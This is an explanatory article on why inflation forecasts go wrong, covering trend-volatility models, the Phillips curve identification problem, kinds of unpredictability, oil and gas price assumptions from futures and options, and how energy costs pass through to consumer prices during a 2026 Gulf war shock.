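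Two fixed periods are a crude description, so Stock and Watson also let the size of the shocks change every quarter. The logarithms of both variances follow random walks:

$$\ln \sigma_{\eta,t}^2 = \ln \sigma_{\eta,t-1}^2 + \nu_{\eta,t} \qquad\qquad \ln \sigma_{\varepsilon,t}^2 = \ln \sigma_{\varepsilon,t-1}^2 + \nu_{\varepsilon,t}$$

On this version's estimates, the standard deviation of the trend shocks was about 0.5 points from the mid-1950s to 1970, nearly 1.5 from 1970 to 1983, and below 0.2 by 2004. Forecasters using this model have to guess the size of future shocks as well as their direction. Stock and Watson set the variance of the volatility shocks ν at 0.2 per quarter. At that setting, a one-standard-deviation rise in volatility over two years almost doubles the size of the typical trend shock.

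Inflation also tends to become more volatile as it rises. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) finds that euro area inflation has been more volatile when above target, and that energy prices account for half to two-thirds of the difference. Forecast errors from years of low inflation are therefore a poor guide to errors after an energy shock.

### Easier to forecast, harder to beat a simple rule

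The trend model explains a puzzle in the American record. Between 1970-83 and 1984-2004, the typical error of an autoregression forecasting inflation over the next four quarters fell from 1.89 points to 0.62. In that sense inflation became much easier to forecast. Yet models with more economics in them lost their advantage. Stock and Watson compared mean squared errors with those of the autoregression, so a ratio below 1 means a more accurate forecast:

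| Forecast for the next four quarters | 1970-83 | 1984-2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Model using unemployment | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Average inflation over the past four quarters | 1.06 | 0.89 |

The best forecast in the trend model is a weighted average of past inflation, with weights that decline by a constant factor each quarter. When the trend moves a lot, recent data should get most of the weight. The estimates for 1960-83 give the latest quarter 72% of the weight. Those for 1984-2004 give it only 34%, and the last four quarters together about 81%. The simple rule gives each of the last four quarters 25%, which is close to the best weighting for the later period but far from it for the earlier one. By the 1990s the rule happened to be nearly optimal, so a more elaborate model could improve on it only slightly.

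Unemployment and output also fluctuated less after the mid-1980s, so the unemployment model would have explained less of the variation in inflation even if the link between unemployment and inflation had not changed. How inflation depended on its own past values also changed, and the older equations did not allow for this.

The evidence is weaker than the ratios suggest. Stock and Watson warn that many of the differences are within sampling error. Their basic model also fits quarterly consumer prices less well than the GDP price index, although the trend shocks shrank in the consumer price data too.

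### Why successful policy leaves little to predict

Stock and Watson call better monetary policy the obvious explanation for the steadier trend, but they do not test it and add that "obvious explanations are not always the right ones." There is good theoretical reason to expect better policy to steady the trend.

Suppose the gap between inflation and the target in two years will be

$$f - r + u,$$

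where *f* is the part that the central bank can foresee, *r* is the amount that its interest-rate changes will take off and *u* is everything it cannot foresee. A bank that wants to hit the target sets *r* equal to *f*, and the gap is then just *u*. If a wage boom is going to add one point to inflation, for example, the bank raises rates by enough to take one point off. An outside forecaster who spots the boom and predicts 3% instead of 2% will probably be wrong, despite being right about the boom.

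A successful bank's misses at its policy horizon should therefore be unrelated to anything it knew at the time. If the bank always removed only 80% of *f*, the remaining 20% would make its misses partly predictable. This could mean the bank forecasts badly, misjudges the strength of its own policy or has chosen not to offset the whole shock.

That last possibility is common after supply shocks, when the bank has to weigh inflation against lost output. Part of the deviation then remains predictable. Interest rates also work too slowly to offset most of what the bank can foresee for the next six months. The argument is therefore strongest for demand shocks at horizons of about two years.

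Successful policy also makes the Phillips curve, the relationship between economic slack and inflation, harder to detect. Inflation often seems unrelated to the output gap, the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (McLeay and Tenreyro, 2020) shows that this can happen even when the relationship holds.

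A small example shows how. Suppose that every extra point of output gap adds half a point to inflation, and that cost shocks *u* add to inflation directly:

$$\text{inflation gap} = 0.5 \times \text{output gap} + u$$

A central bank that keeps inflation exactly on target has to push the output gap to −2*u* after a cost shock of *u*. Output then moves while inflation doesn't, so an economist who plots inflation against the output gap finds a slope of zero. If the bank instead lets half of each cost shock through to inflation, the inflation gap is 0.5*u* and the output gap is −*u*. The economist then finds a slope of −0.5, although the true slope is +0.5. If this bank also offsets all demand shocks, the data contain no effects of those shocks that the economist could use to correct the mistake.

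McLeay and Tenreyro suggest ways around the problem, including controlling for supply shocks and using regional data. Regional data help because a central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country and so cannot offset a boom in a single region. The problem matters for forecasting because an equation with a weak link between output and inflation may forecast well while policy succeeds, then understate inflation when a boom goes unchecked.

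### Can chance explain errors in one direction?

The errors after 2021 seem to contradict the idea that misses are random, because most of them were in the same direction.

Random misses need not balance over a few years, however. Two-year forecasts made in neighbouring quarters share seven of their eight future quarters, so the same shocks affect both. In the illustrative autoregression, the correlation between neighbouring two-year errors is 0.79 even though the forecaster has the perfect model. Goodhart and Pradhan also point out that a shock and the recovery from it can take years, so even the best possible forecasts will have long runs of misses in the same direction. If three independent shocks had caused all the errors after 2021, there would be a one in four chance that all three pushed in the same direction.

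Chance explains the direction of the errors more easily than their size. At the end of 2022 British inflation was nearly nine percentage points above target, whereas in quiet times two-year forecasts typically missed by about one point. If forecast errors were normally distributed with that typical size, a nine-point miss would be practically impossible. Either very large shocks had always been more likely than they seemed in the quiet years, or the economy had changed.

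A change in the economy would also make the forecasters' record harder to judge. Coroneo notes that forecasts that made the best use of the information available can look inefficient afterwards if economic relationships have shifted. So we can't tell from the surge alone whether the forecasters' methods were at fault. The long runs of errors in one direction during the calmer decades before it are better evidence against those methods, because no single large shock explains them.

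### Known odds, rare draws and changed odds

In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, the econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon call these possibilities intrinsic, instance and extrinsic unpredictability. An article that Hendry co-wrote for the Oxford Martin School uses dice to explain them.

Intrinsic unpredictability means that the odds are known and no available information improves on them. With a fair die, three sixes in a row come up once in 216 tries on average, but nobody can predict which try it will be. The quarterly noise in Stock and Watson's model is unpredictable in the same way, so a forecaster can state its usual size but can't predict its value in a given quarter.

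Instance unpredictability means that forecasters cannot tell when the next extreme outcome will come or how large it will be, even if they know the odds and the odds have not changed. The probability of rolling ten sixes in a row is about one in 60 million, but someone would probably do it if a billion people tried every day. In economics, extreme outcomes can be much more common than a normal distribution implies. Forecasters don't know exactly how common, because the data contain few of them.

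Extrinsic unpredictability means that the odds change without warning. For example, a cheat at dice may fit a magnet that makes sixes more likely, while the other players go on using the old probabilities. A forecasting equation fails in the same way if firms begin to change prices more often after it was fitted.

Repeated surprises help distinguish a rare outcome from a change in the odds. For any distribution with a finite variance, an outcome at least ten standard deviations from the average has a probability of at most one in 100. Two such outcomes in a row, if they are independent, have a probability of at most one in 10,000. But after the average changes, repeated surprises are normal because outcomes gather around the new average.

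Because of base effects, a single jump in energy prices produces four surprisingly high quarterly figures for annual inflation. In the first months after an energy shock, forecasters therefore cannot easily tell a one-time jump from the start of a higher trend. A forecast of no further rise, which would be right after a one-time jump, will be badly wrong if the trend has risen.

Missing information and changing odds also lead to different kinds of error. Hendry and Mizon prove that forecasters who lack some useful information, but know the correct odds given what they have, make larger errors without being biased. When the odds change, the same forecasters become biased and stay biased until they notice. A long run of errors in one direction is therefore a reason to suspect a change, though a single long-lived shock can produce the same pattern.

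Forecasters can adapt to a change once it has happened. Hendry and Mizon tried this on Japanese exports, which collapsed in 2008-09. An ordinary autoregression kept predicting too much during the fall and too little during the recovery. A "robust" version, which mostly projected the latest change forward, cut the RMSE by about a fifth, though it overshot at the turning points. These forecasts were for only one month ahead, and over two years there is ample time for the odds to change again.

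Explaining a change afterwards is also much easier than predicting it. Hendry and Mizon give the example of oil prices, which often help to explain past inflation. Adding oil prices to a model improves a forecast only if the forecaster can predict them, and they are at least as hard to predict as inflation.

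## Why oil and gas prices are hard to assume correctly

An inflation forecast needs a path for oil and gas prices because households buy energy directly and firms use it to make almost everything else. Forecasters usually take the path from the futures market, hold the latest price constant or use a model of supply and demand. In 2026, using futures prices instead of holding the latest price constant changed forecasts of euro area inflation by a whole percentage point.

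### Three ways to get a price path

Many central banks take their assumed path for energy prices from the futures curve, which consists of today's prices for delivery in successive months. Another option is the no-change rule, which holds the latest price constant. A third is a model of supply and demand that links the oil price to production and world economic activity, so it can also estimate how a given loss of supply would affect the price.

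When the futures curve is flat, the first two methods produce the same price assumption. During a shortage the curve usually slopes downwards, because traders expect supply to recover. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) assumed that prices would follow the futures curve, but the staff also calculated what would happen if prices stayed where they were on 21 May. In that case, oil would be 35% more expensive in 2027 than on the futures path, and inflation would be one percentage point higher in both 2027 and 2028.

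The assumed price also depends on when forecasters collect futures prices. ECB staff normally average them over ten working days. After the war began, the ECB (2026) shortened this to three days for its March projections, so that the average contained only wartime prices. The assumed oil price peaked at $79 a barrel in a draft using prices up to 4 March, and at $90 in the final version, which used prices up to 11 March. The final inflation forecast for 2026 was 0.3 percentage points higher than the draft's. By late May, the futures price for the third quarter was above $100.

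### What a futures price contains besides an expectation

It is tempting to treat the futures price as the price that traders expect. But traders also use futures to get rid of risk, and whoever takes on the risk wants to be paid for it. Baumeister and Kilian (2016), in *A General Approach to Recovering Market Expectations from Futures Prices*, show how this payment enters the price. Let *F* be the futures price, *S* the market price on the delivery date and *Q* the value that investors place on an extra dollar in each possible outcome. Neither side pays the other when they sign the contract, so its value at that moment must be zero:

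$$E[Q(S-F)] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = E(S) + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(S,Q)}{E(Q)}$$

The last term is the risk premium. It is positive if oil tends to be expensive when investors most need money.

Suppose oil will cost $80 if a war ends and $140 if it continues, and the war has a 25% chance of continuing. The expected price is $95. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to investors if the war continues, with *Q* equal to 1.6 in that case and 0.8 otherwise. The average of *Q* is then 1, and the futures price is

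$$0.75 \times 0.8 \times 80 + 0.25 \times 1.6 \times 140 = 104.$$

A forecaster who took the $104 futures price as the expected price would overestimate the price of oil by $9 on average. The premium can also be negative. If oil is expensive because the world economy is booming, an extra dollar is worth less at that time, so the futures price is below the expected price.

Economists cannot observe the risk premium in oil futures prices, and their estimates of it vary widely. Baumeister and Kilian compared seventeen models and found that estimates for the same month differed by as much as $61 a barrel, in May 2008, shortly before oil prices collapsed.

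Baumeister and Kilian subtracted each estimated premium from the futures price and checked which adjusted price had predicted oil best. If a model gets the premium right, the adjusted price is the true expected price, which by definition has the smallest mean squared error. A model by James Hamilton and Cynthia Wu, which infers the premium from futures prices for different delivery dates, performed best. In a further test using only data available when each forecast was made, its adjusted prices were more accurate than ordinary futures prices up to nine months ahead, though Baumeister and Kilian call this evidence tentative.

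### Futures against the no-change rule

Oil can be stored, which helps explain why the latest price is hard to beat as a forecast. If traders expect oil to be much more expensive next year, they can buy it now and keep it, which raises today's price. Today's price therefore reflects much of what traders know about the future.

Alquist and Kilian (2010) tested forecasts one to twelve months ahead for 1991 to early 2007 and found that assuming no change in the oil price tended to be more accurate than using futures prices. *Forecasting the Price of Oil* (Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson, 2011) extended the test to the end of 2009. Over this longer period, futures had a slightly smaller mean squared error at every horizon up to a year, but the difference was statistically significant only at twelve months, and only in daily data. In that case, the mean squared error was 7% smaller, which makes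 the typical miss less than 4% smaller.

Even this small advantage depended on the crash of 2008. When Alquist and colleagues left out the data after March 2008, the twelve-month futures price was less accurate than the no-change rule. At horizons from two to seven years, futures were less accurate even with the crash included.

Other methods helped mainly at short horizons. Using recent changes in industrial raw material prices reduced the mean squared error of three-month oil forecasts by more than a fifth, probably because strong world demand was pushing up all commodity prices. This method would be less useful in a war that cuts off only oil. Professional forecasters surveyed by Consensus Economics did not significantly beat the no-change rule, which assumes the price will stay the same, at three or twelve months. Statistical models of the world oil market did beat it at short horizons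 when forecasting the real (inflation-adjusted) oil price. Beyond one or two years, the no-change rule was usually best again.

Later studies report better results for futures. *Predicting crude oil prices* closely reproduced the 2010 results, but found that the relative accuracy of futures and the no-change rule changed when the data were extended to August 2016. Garratt, Vahey and Zhang (2018) tested averages of several models' forecasts of the real oil price up to 2017 and found that a model based on futures improved accuracy at longer horizons.

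*Futures Prices are Useful Predictors of the Spot Price of Crude Oil* (Ellwanger and Snudden, 2023) concludes that futures significantly outperform monthly no-change forecasts, and that longer-dated futures have become better predictors since the mid-2000s. Using end-of-month futures prices instead of monthly averages also made the forecasts much more accurate. Part of that gain probably comes from newer information, which would also help a no-change forecast.

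The futures curve is therefore a reasonable choice for an inflation forecast today, and the case for it is stronger than it was in 2010. But the ranking of forecasting methods has changed as more data have become available, and a method can be more accurate than the no-change rule and still have large errors.

### The Bank of England's two gas price errors

These tests all cover crude oil, but in Britain the assumption about gas prices was the furthest off. In August 2021 the Bank of England took its assumed path for gas prices from the market. Wholesale prices then rose to record levels. In the third quarter of 2022 the path was 77% below the spot price (the price for immediate delivery), so gas cost more than four times what the Bank had assumed. Much of the later error in its inflation forecasts came from this gap.

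A year later the Bank made the opposite mistake. Its August 2022 forecast started from the right price, near the peak, but followed a convention the Bank had described in 2019 and assumed that energy would stay expensive. The Monetary Policy Committee considered the lower prices implied by the futures curve only as an alternative scenario.

In November 2022 the Bank went back to the futures curve for its central projection. By then the government had capped household energy prices and had used the futures path to set that policy, so a forecast combining the cap with permanently high wholesale prices would have been inconsistent. Wholesale prices then fell even faster than the futures curve implied. In both August and November the Bank had predicted a prolonged fall in GDP, and cheaper gas was one reason it didn't happen.

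Assuming constant prices in August 2022 was defensible, since that rule had performed better than the alternatives at two years in tests on oil prices up to 2009. But those tests average over many ordinary months. When a shortage has pushed a price to several times its usual level, there is more reason to expect a fall, as buyers cut back and new supplies arrive. The futures curve reflected this and was closer to what happened, but was still far off.

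The two errors also show that choosing a method by its latest error is risky. The market path was much too low in 2021, so a forecaster judging by that error alone would have distrusted it in August 2022, when it was the better guide.

### Why wars make the problem worse

In the short run, neither supply nor demand responds much to energy prices. People still have to heat their homes and drive to work, and new wells take years to develop. It therefore takes a large price rise to close even a small gap between supply and demand. Economists measure these responses with elasticities, the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price. As a rough rule,

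$$\text{price rise} \approx \frac{\text{share of supply lost}}{\text{demand elasticity} + \text{supply elasticity}},$$

where both elasticities are positive numbers.

About a fifth of the world's oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, so losing 40% of that flow would remove 8% of world supply. If the price elasticities of supply and demand were both 0.1, the price would have to rise by about 40%. If both were 0.05, it would have to rise by 80%. A forecaster who knew how much oil was missing could still misjudge the price rise by a factor of two because of a small error in the elasticities. In March 2026 the ECB estimated that a 40% loss of the strait's oil and gas flows would push oil prices a third above their futures path and gas prices 73% above theirs, after allowing for some oil to be rerouted through pipelines.

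Forecasters don't know how much oil supply will be lost, because that depends on decisions by a few governments and on what their armed forces destroy. A blockade can end within days of an agreement, while a damaged export terminal may take years to repair. Forecasters can't learn much from past data about how likely each is.

An average is also less useful when the possible outcomes are far apart. In the example above, the expected oil price was $95, but the actual price would be either $80 or $140. An inflation forecast based on $95 would be wrong whether the war ended or not.

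Gas prices are even harder to predict than oil prices, because gas has no single world price. Most Middle Eastern gas goes to Asia, so when shipments stop, Asian buyers compete with Europeans for cargoes from elsewhere. Prices in the United States rise much less. A European forecaster therefore has to predict Asian demand and the level of Europe's gas stocks as well as the course of the war. European stocks were unusually low in March 2026, which the ECB says is why traders saw a greater risk of a sharp rise in gas prices than in oil prices.

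### Probabilities from option prices

Oil and gas option prices imply odds for a range of possible energy prices. A call option gives its holder the right to buy oil on a later date at a fixed price, called the strike. An option with a strike of $110 pays $30 if oil ends up at $140 and nothing if it ends up at $80.

The price difference between two options with neighbouring strikes implies a probability. With the values of *Q* assumed earlier, the $110 option costs 0.25 × 1.6 × $30, or $12.00, and a $111 option costs $11.60. Someone who buys the first and sells the second pays 40 cents and receives $1 if the war continues. Ignoring interest, the implied probability of a high oil price is 40%. Repeating the calculation with real market data across many strikes gives a probability distribution.

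But the true probability in the example was 25%. The option prices imply 40% because investors will pay extra for money that arrives when oil is expensive. Economists call probabilities calculated this way "risk-neutral" because they would match the true ones only if nobody minded risk.

ECB staff derive these distributions from options on Brent crude and on gas at the TTF, the Dutch trading hub that sets the European benchmark price. The table gives their June 2026 results for 2027. The oil and gas columns show differences from the futures path, and the last column shows the effect on inflation in percentage points.

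| Energy price path | Oil price | Gas price | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −40% | −41% | −1.2 |
| 25th percentile | −16% | −20% | −0.5 |
| 75th percentile | +19% | +30% | +0.6 |
| 95th percentile | +61% | +117% | +2.1 |
| Prices constant from 21 May | +35% | +25% | +1.0 |

The central projection for 2027 was 2.3%, but energy prices between their 5th and 95th percentiles could alone put inflation anywhere from 1.1% to 4.4%. This calculation assumes unchanged interest rates and the models' normal pass-through. An oil price held at its May level is well above the 75th percentile, so options prices implied less than a one in four chance that oil would stay that expensive.

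In June the ECB also used the 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles as the energy paths in its scenarios, and *Outlook for the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026) shows that it updated them in September. These paths are easy to misread because prices have a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile in any one quarter, but a smaller chance of staying above it for two and a half years. The chance that oil and gas both stay above it for that long is smaller still. The distribution also widens with the horizon because more can happen, which is part of the reason oil on the highest path is still 63% above the futures path at the end of 2028.

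The percentiles are also risk-neutral, so if investors fear expensive oil, as they probably do in a war, the true chance of exceeding the 95th percentile is below 5%. Calculating the true chance requires an estimate of how much investors pay to avoid risk, and Baumeister and Kilian's results show that such estimates can differ widely. The ECB's staff attach no probabilities to their scenarios, even though the energy paths come from a probability distribution.

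By September, European gas prices had risen well above the June futures path. Il Foglio's *The ECB raises interest rates* (2026) put the price at nearly €80 per megawatt-hour on 10 September. In June, the 75th percentile for the third quarter was €60 and the 95th was €98. The June odds may still have been right, because prices should exceed the 75th percentile a quarter of the time, and a single day's price can differ a lot from a quarterly average.

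## How energy costs reach household bills and shop prices

After assuming a path for oil and gas prices, a forecaster still has to estimate its effect on consumer prices. The direct effect comes from the energy households buy, and the indirect effect comes from energy costs that firms pass on in the prices of other goods and services. In April 2026, two months into the war on Iran, the Bank of England expected the direct effect to add 0.9 percentage points to British inflation by the third quarter, compared with its February forecast, and the indirect effect to add 0.3 points.

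### From crude oil to the petrol pump

Before the war a barrel of Brent crude cost $64, and a litre of petrol in Britain cost just over 130p. A barrel holds 159 litres, so at $1.35 to the pound the crude in a litre cost about 30p. Fuel duty took another 53p, and value added tax (VAT) adds 20% to everything, including the duty. That leaves about 25p for refining, transport and the retailer. Suppose crude then rises by 50% and nothing else changes:

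| Pence per litre | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 30 | 45 |
| Refining, transport and retailing | 25 | 25 |
| Fuel duty | 53 | 53 |
| VAT | 22 | 25 |
| Pump price | 130 | 148 |

The pump price rises by only 14%, mainly because duty is a fixed sum per litre. If motor fuel makes up 3% of the consumer basket, the direct effect on headline inflation is

$$3\% \times \frac{18}{130} \approx 0.4 \text{ percentage points.}$$

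In the United States, where fuel taxes are lower, crude accounts for about half the retail price, according to Barclays research reported by Catenaa. The same rise in crude would therefore increase American pump prices by about 25%.

The percentage effect also grows as oil becomes more expensive, because the fixed duty becomes a smaller part of the price. A 10% rise in crude adds 2.7% to the British pump price when crude is at $64 a barrel, and 3.6% when crude is at $100 and petrol is at 157p a litre.

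By April 2026, crude had risen by 56%. That alone should have taken petrol to about 150p a litre, but petrol cost about 157p and diesel had reached 190p. The Middle East refines a large share of the world's diesel, so the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut the supply of finished fuel as well as crude, and refining margins widened. The Bank of England estimated that motor fuel would add 0.7 percentage points to April inflation. The rise in crude accounts for only about 0.5 points, so a forecaster who had known the crude price in advance would still have missed roughly a third of the effect.

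Changes in crude oil prices take two to three weeks to reach the pump, according to a Barclays estimate that Megan Greene, a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, reported in a June speech. Greene (2026) notes in *Here we go again?* that British fuel prices rose by about 15% in April, the largest monthly rise since at least 1988. Arce, Battistini and colleagues (2026) find in *A tale of two energy crises* that increases in crude prices tend to pass through to the pump more strongly than decreases. A forecaster who assumes that oil will soon become cheaper should therefore not expect petrol to fall as quickly as it rose.

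### Gas and electricity bills

Household gas and electricity prices respond more slowly. Suppliers buy much of their gas weeks or months before they need it, and Ofgem accounts for those purchase prices when it sets its price cap each quarter. The cap limits what suppliers can charge per unit of energy and per day, and Ofgem expresses it as the annual bill of a typical household.

The war began on 28 February 2026, too late to affect the April to June cap of £1,641. The Bank expected the first increase in July, of 16% to about £1,900. This was smaller than the average rise of 37% in wholesale gas futures because household bills also cover pipes, cables, government levies and the supplier's own costs, none of which depend much on the gas price.

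The delay helps forecasters only for the next quarter or two, for which the wholesale prices that determine the cap are already partly known. In April the Bank expected a cap of about £1,900 for the last quarter of 2026, but the actual figure was £1,723. Tax relief on electricity bills may explain part of the difference.

Many households do not pay the capped price. Close to 40% were on fixed tariffs in April 2026, compared with about 25% when Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022. These households keep their old price until their contract ends. About 1.5 million households heat with oil, which has no cap, and they were paying more within weeks. An equation fitted to 2022 data would give the wrong timing for 2026 because more households were on fixed tariffs.

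The link between gas and electricity prices has also changed, at least in the euro area. In most European power markets, the most expensive power station needed at a given moment sets the price for all of them, and that station often burns gas. Wholesale electricity prices therefore followed gas prices closely in 2021-22. Arce and colleagues find a much weaker response in 2026, which they attribute to the growth of renewable power. In Britain, gas is still the most important influence on the electricity price, according to Greene.

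Governments can also keep energy costs from reaching household bills in full. In early 2023 the British government's Energy Price Guarantee held the typical bill at £2,500. Under Ofgem's cap alone, it would have been £4,279, or 71% higher. If gas and electricity made up 4% of the consumer price basket, the guarantee kept consumer prices almost 3% lower than they would otherwise have been. A forecaster in early 2022 could not have predicted the guarantee from gas market data, because the government had not yet decided on it.

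The direct effect reverses if energy prices fall back. In the Bank's April scenario where oil and gas prices followed futures markets, energy added 0.5 percentage points to annual inflation in the second quarter of 2026 and subtracted 0.3 points two years later. So a forecaster who overestimates how long oil will stay expensive makes a larger error at the end of the second year than the original effect would suggest.

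### From firms' costs to other prices

Energy accounts for an average of about 3% of operating costs at British firms outside the energy sector, but the share varies widely between types of firm. The table uses the Bank's 2023 figures to show how much each type would have to raise its prices to recover a 50% increase in its energy bill, if prices moved in proportion to costs.

| Type of firm | Energy as a share of costs | Price rise needed |
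|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| All firms outside the energy sector | 3% | 1.5% |
| Accommodation | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Air transport | 29.6% | 15% |

Higher energy prices raise a hotel's costs first through its own energy bills and then through the food and laundry services it buys, because its suppliers' energy bills have risen too. Economists trace these links with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. They can use the tables to estimate the total cost increase fairly well, but not its timing.

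How soon a rise in wholesale energy prices reaches firms depends largely on their contracts. Nearly 60% of British firms had a fixed-price gas contract in spring 2026. Among firms with at least ten employees, about half had six months or more before their gas price would change. If wholesale prices fell back within that time, some of these firms would never pay the higher price. Small firms were much less likely to have fixed their energy costs.

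Firms also absorb part of the increase. When the Bank surveyed them in April, 64% expected to raise their prices because of energy costs and 68% expected lower profit margins. After past energy shocks, British firms' margins fell and stayed low for several years. This time margins were already thin, which may leave firms less room to absorb costs. But after the 1979 oil shock, margins fell again even though they had not yet recovered from the 1973 shock.

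Food prices respond fastest, but in stages. Fuel for lorries, greenhouses and factories becomes more expensive first. Fertiliser follows, because producers use natural gas to make ammonia, one of its main ingredients. About a third of the world's fertiliser exports also normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Many British farmers had already bought their fertiliser for the 2026 season, so the higher cost would affect later harvests. Farmers who use less fertiliser also grow less, which raises food prices again. The Bank's staff expected food inflation of 4.6% by September 2026. Businesses in contact with the Bank thought it could reach 6-7% by the end of the year, but were unsure about both the size and the timing.

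The prices of other goods respond more slowly. The Bank expected inflation in goods other than food, energy, alcohol and tobacco to average about 1% over the six months from April, almost unchanged from its forecast before the war.

Air fares show how a large cost increase can take months to appear in the official figures. European jet fuel prices rose by 87% after the war began. Given energy's share of air transport costs, that would raise an airline's costs by about a quarter. But some airlines had bought fuel in advance, and the ONS collects many fares one, three or six months before the flight. A ticket for October may therefore enter the index at a price recorded in April.

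### Shortages as well as high prices

Inflation forecasts usually represent a war in the Gulf as a higher path for oil and gas prices. This leaves out the additional effect if factories cannot get the materials they need at all. Aguilar, Boeckelmann and Kornprobst (2026) estimated that effect for the ECB in *Beyond energy prices*.

Non-energy goods from the Gulf make up less than 1% of most advanced economies' non-energy imports, but some of them are hard to replace. A complete disruption of Gulf exports could remove a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling, and a fifth of its methanol, a raw material for plastics and other chemicals. Aluminium and fertiliser supplies are also at risk. Much of the damage to Europe would come indirectly, through Asian manufacturers that depend on the Gulf.

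Aguilar and colleagues ran two scenarios in a model that links industries across countries. In the first, the Gulf stops exporting energy. In the second, it also stops exporting industrial goods. The figures are the peak effects on annual inflation, in percentage points, and are in addition to the effect of higher world energy prices.

| | Energy exports stop | All these exports stop |
|---|---|---|
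| Euro area | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| China | 2.3 | 2.6 |

All the peaks come in 2027, well over a year after the war began. These cases are deliberately severe, with a complete and lasting loss of supply and no use of strategic reserves. Tensions had eased by July, when the analysis appeared.

The results also depend on how easily firms can replace a missing input, which economists know only roughly. In a companion calculation for the energy scenario, euro area production falls by 3% if firms can hardly substitute other inputs and by 0.4% if they can do so easily. Each assumption is reasonable for a different period, because a factory that cannot change its inputs within a month may manage it within two years.

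### Why firms ignore small cost rises and react together to large ones

Changing a price costs money because a firm has to print new lists, update its systems and explain the change to customers. These costs are about the same for a 1% rise as for a 10% rise, but the loss from charging the wrong price grows roughly with the square of the gap between the actual price and the most profitable one. Suppose a gap of *g* per cent costs a firm £10 × *g*² in lost profit, and a price change costs £1,000. At a gap of 2% the loss is only £40, so the firm leaves its price alone. It changes the price once the gap reaches 10%, when the loss equals the £1,000 cost of the change.

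Economists call this state-dependent pricing. The alternative is time-dependent pricing, in which firms review prices on a schedule. In its most common version, the Calvo model, every firm has the same fixed chance of changing its price each month, whatever has happened to its costs.

The difference matters most after a large shock. Suppose that firms change their prices when the gap reaches *b* = 10% in either direction. Few firms will be close to that limit at any moment, because those that reach it change their price and start again from zero. In the simplest version of the model, the number of firms falls in a straight line from a peak at zero to none at the limit. Now let the most profitable price rise by *c* per cent for every firm, with *c* no larger than *b*. The immediate effects are

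$$\text{share of firms raising prices} = \frac{c^2}{2b^2} \qquad\qquad \text{average price rise} = \frac{c^2}{2b} + \frac{c^3}{6b^2}$$

For comparison, the last column assumes time-dependent pricing, with a tenth of firms changing their prices each month and passing on the cost in full.

| Rise in the most profitable price | Firms raising prices at once | Average price rise, state-dependent | Average price rise, time-dependent |
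|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 6.7% | 1.0% |

Doubling the shock from 5% to 10% more than quadruples the immediate rise in prices if firms change prices when conditions make it worthwhile (state-dependent pricing), but only doubles the rise if the timing of price changes doesn't depend on conditions (time-dependent pricing).

*Large shocks travel fast* (Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara, 2024) found that firms changed prices much more often after the energy shocks of 2022. The researchers built a state-dependent model, set its parameters using data from before the shock, and gave it a large increase in costs. Firms in the model quickly began to change prices more often and passed on their higher costs quickly. The Calvo model, which fixes how often firms change prices on average, did not produce the sudden surge in inflation. Because the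 parameters came only from earlier data, the result is more convincing than one from a model fitted to the surge itself, although the researchers chose the type of model after seeing what had happened.

British survey evidence is consistent with this. In *State and Time-Dependent Pricing*, Bunn, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked firms how they set prices. Firms that change prices in response to events raised them faster in 2022-23 than firms that follow a schedule, and their price growth also slowed faster afterwards. The difference was greater for larger cost shocks. The share of firms that respond to events rose from an estimated 44% before the pandemic to 58% in March 2023, and had fallen only to about 50% by 2026.

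The Bank of England's edition of *State and time dependent pricing* explains that both kinds of firm should pass on about the same share of a cost increase in the long run. State-dependent pricing mainly brings inflation forward, so a forecaster who ignores it after a large shock will predict too little inflation in the first year and, other things equal, too much in the second.

### Evidence from Italian firms

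Most studies of energy shocks use price indices, which cannot show whether many firms raised prices a little or a few raised them a lot. *Gas supply shocks, Uncertainty and Price setting* (Pagano Giorgianni, 2026) separates the two using a quarterly Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 50 employees. If *F* is the share of firms whose prices changed over the past year and *I* is the average change among those firms, the average change across all firms is *F* × *I*. If 80% of firms raise prices by an average of 2% and the rest leave theirs unchanged, the average rise is 1.6%.

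A booming economy can raise both gas prices and firms' prices, so Pagano Giorgianni looked for changes in the gas price that the Italian economy had not caused. He collected 75 news reports of events affecting gas supplies to Europe, such as pipeline explosions, outages in Norway and Russian threats to cut deliveries, and measured how gas futures prices moved on those days. He used these movements to estimate a series of supply shocks and traced their effects on firms.

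The shocks quickly raised electricity prices, as expected in a country that generates about 40% of its power from gas. Firms' prices rose too, and the shocks affected both the share of firms changing prices and the size of the changes. Almost 90% of manufacturers changed their prices in 2022, compared with roughly 80% of all surveyed firms before 2008. Service firms reacted more gradually, but after 2023 they changed their prices by more than manufacturers did. The survey covers a whole year at a time and doesn't distinguish one price change from ten, so it probably understates how much more often firms were changing prices.

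When uncertainty about inflation was low, however, a gas supply shock led firms to charge less than they otherwise would have. Expensive gas leaves customers with less to spend on other things, and in those periods the loss of demand outweighed the higher costs. A forecaster who adds the same amount to inflation after every gas shock could therefore get even the direction of the indirect effect wrong.

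### Why one coefficient does not fit every episode

The size of the shock matters in international data as well. In *Energy shocks and inflation*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Banerjee, De Fiore and colleagues (2026) report that large supply-driven increases in energy prices have had disproportionately large and long-lasting effects on core inflation. They count a month as a large shock if the energy price moved by more than it did in three-quarters of all months. The shocks of 2022 and 2026 were far above that threshold, and there are few past examples of that size.

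Whether firms raise prices also depends on how long they expect the shock to last. A restaurant that expects gas to be cheap again by summer has little reason to raise its menu prices in spring. Firms with fixed energy contracts can wait even longer.

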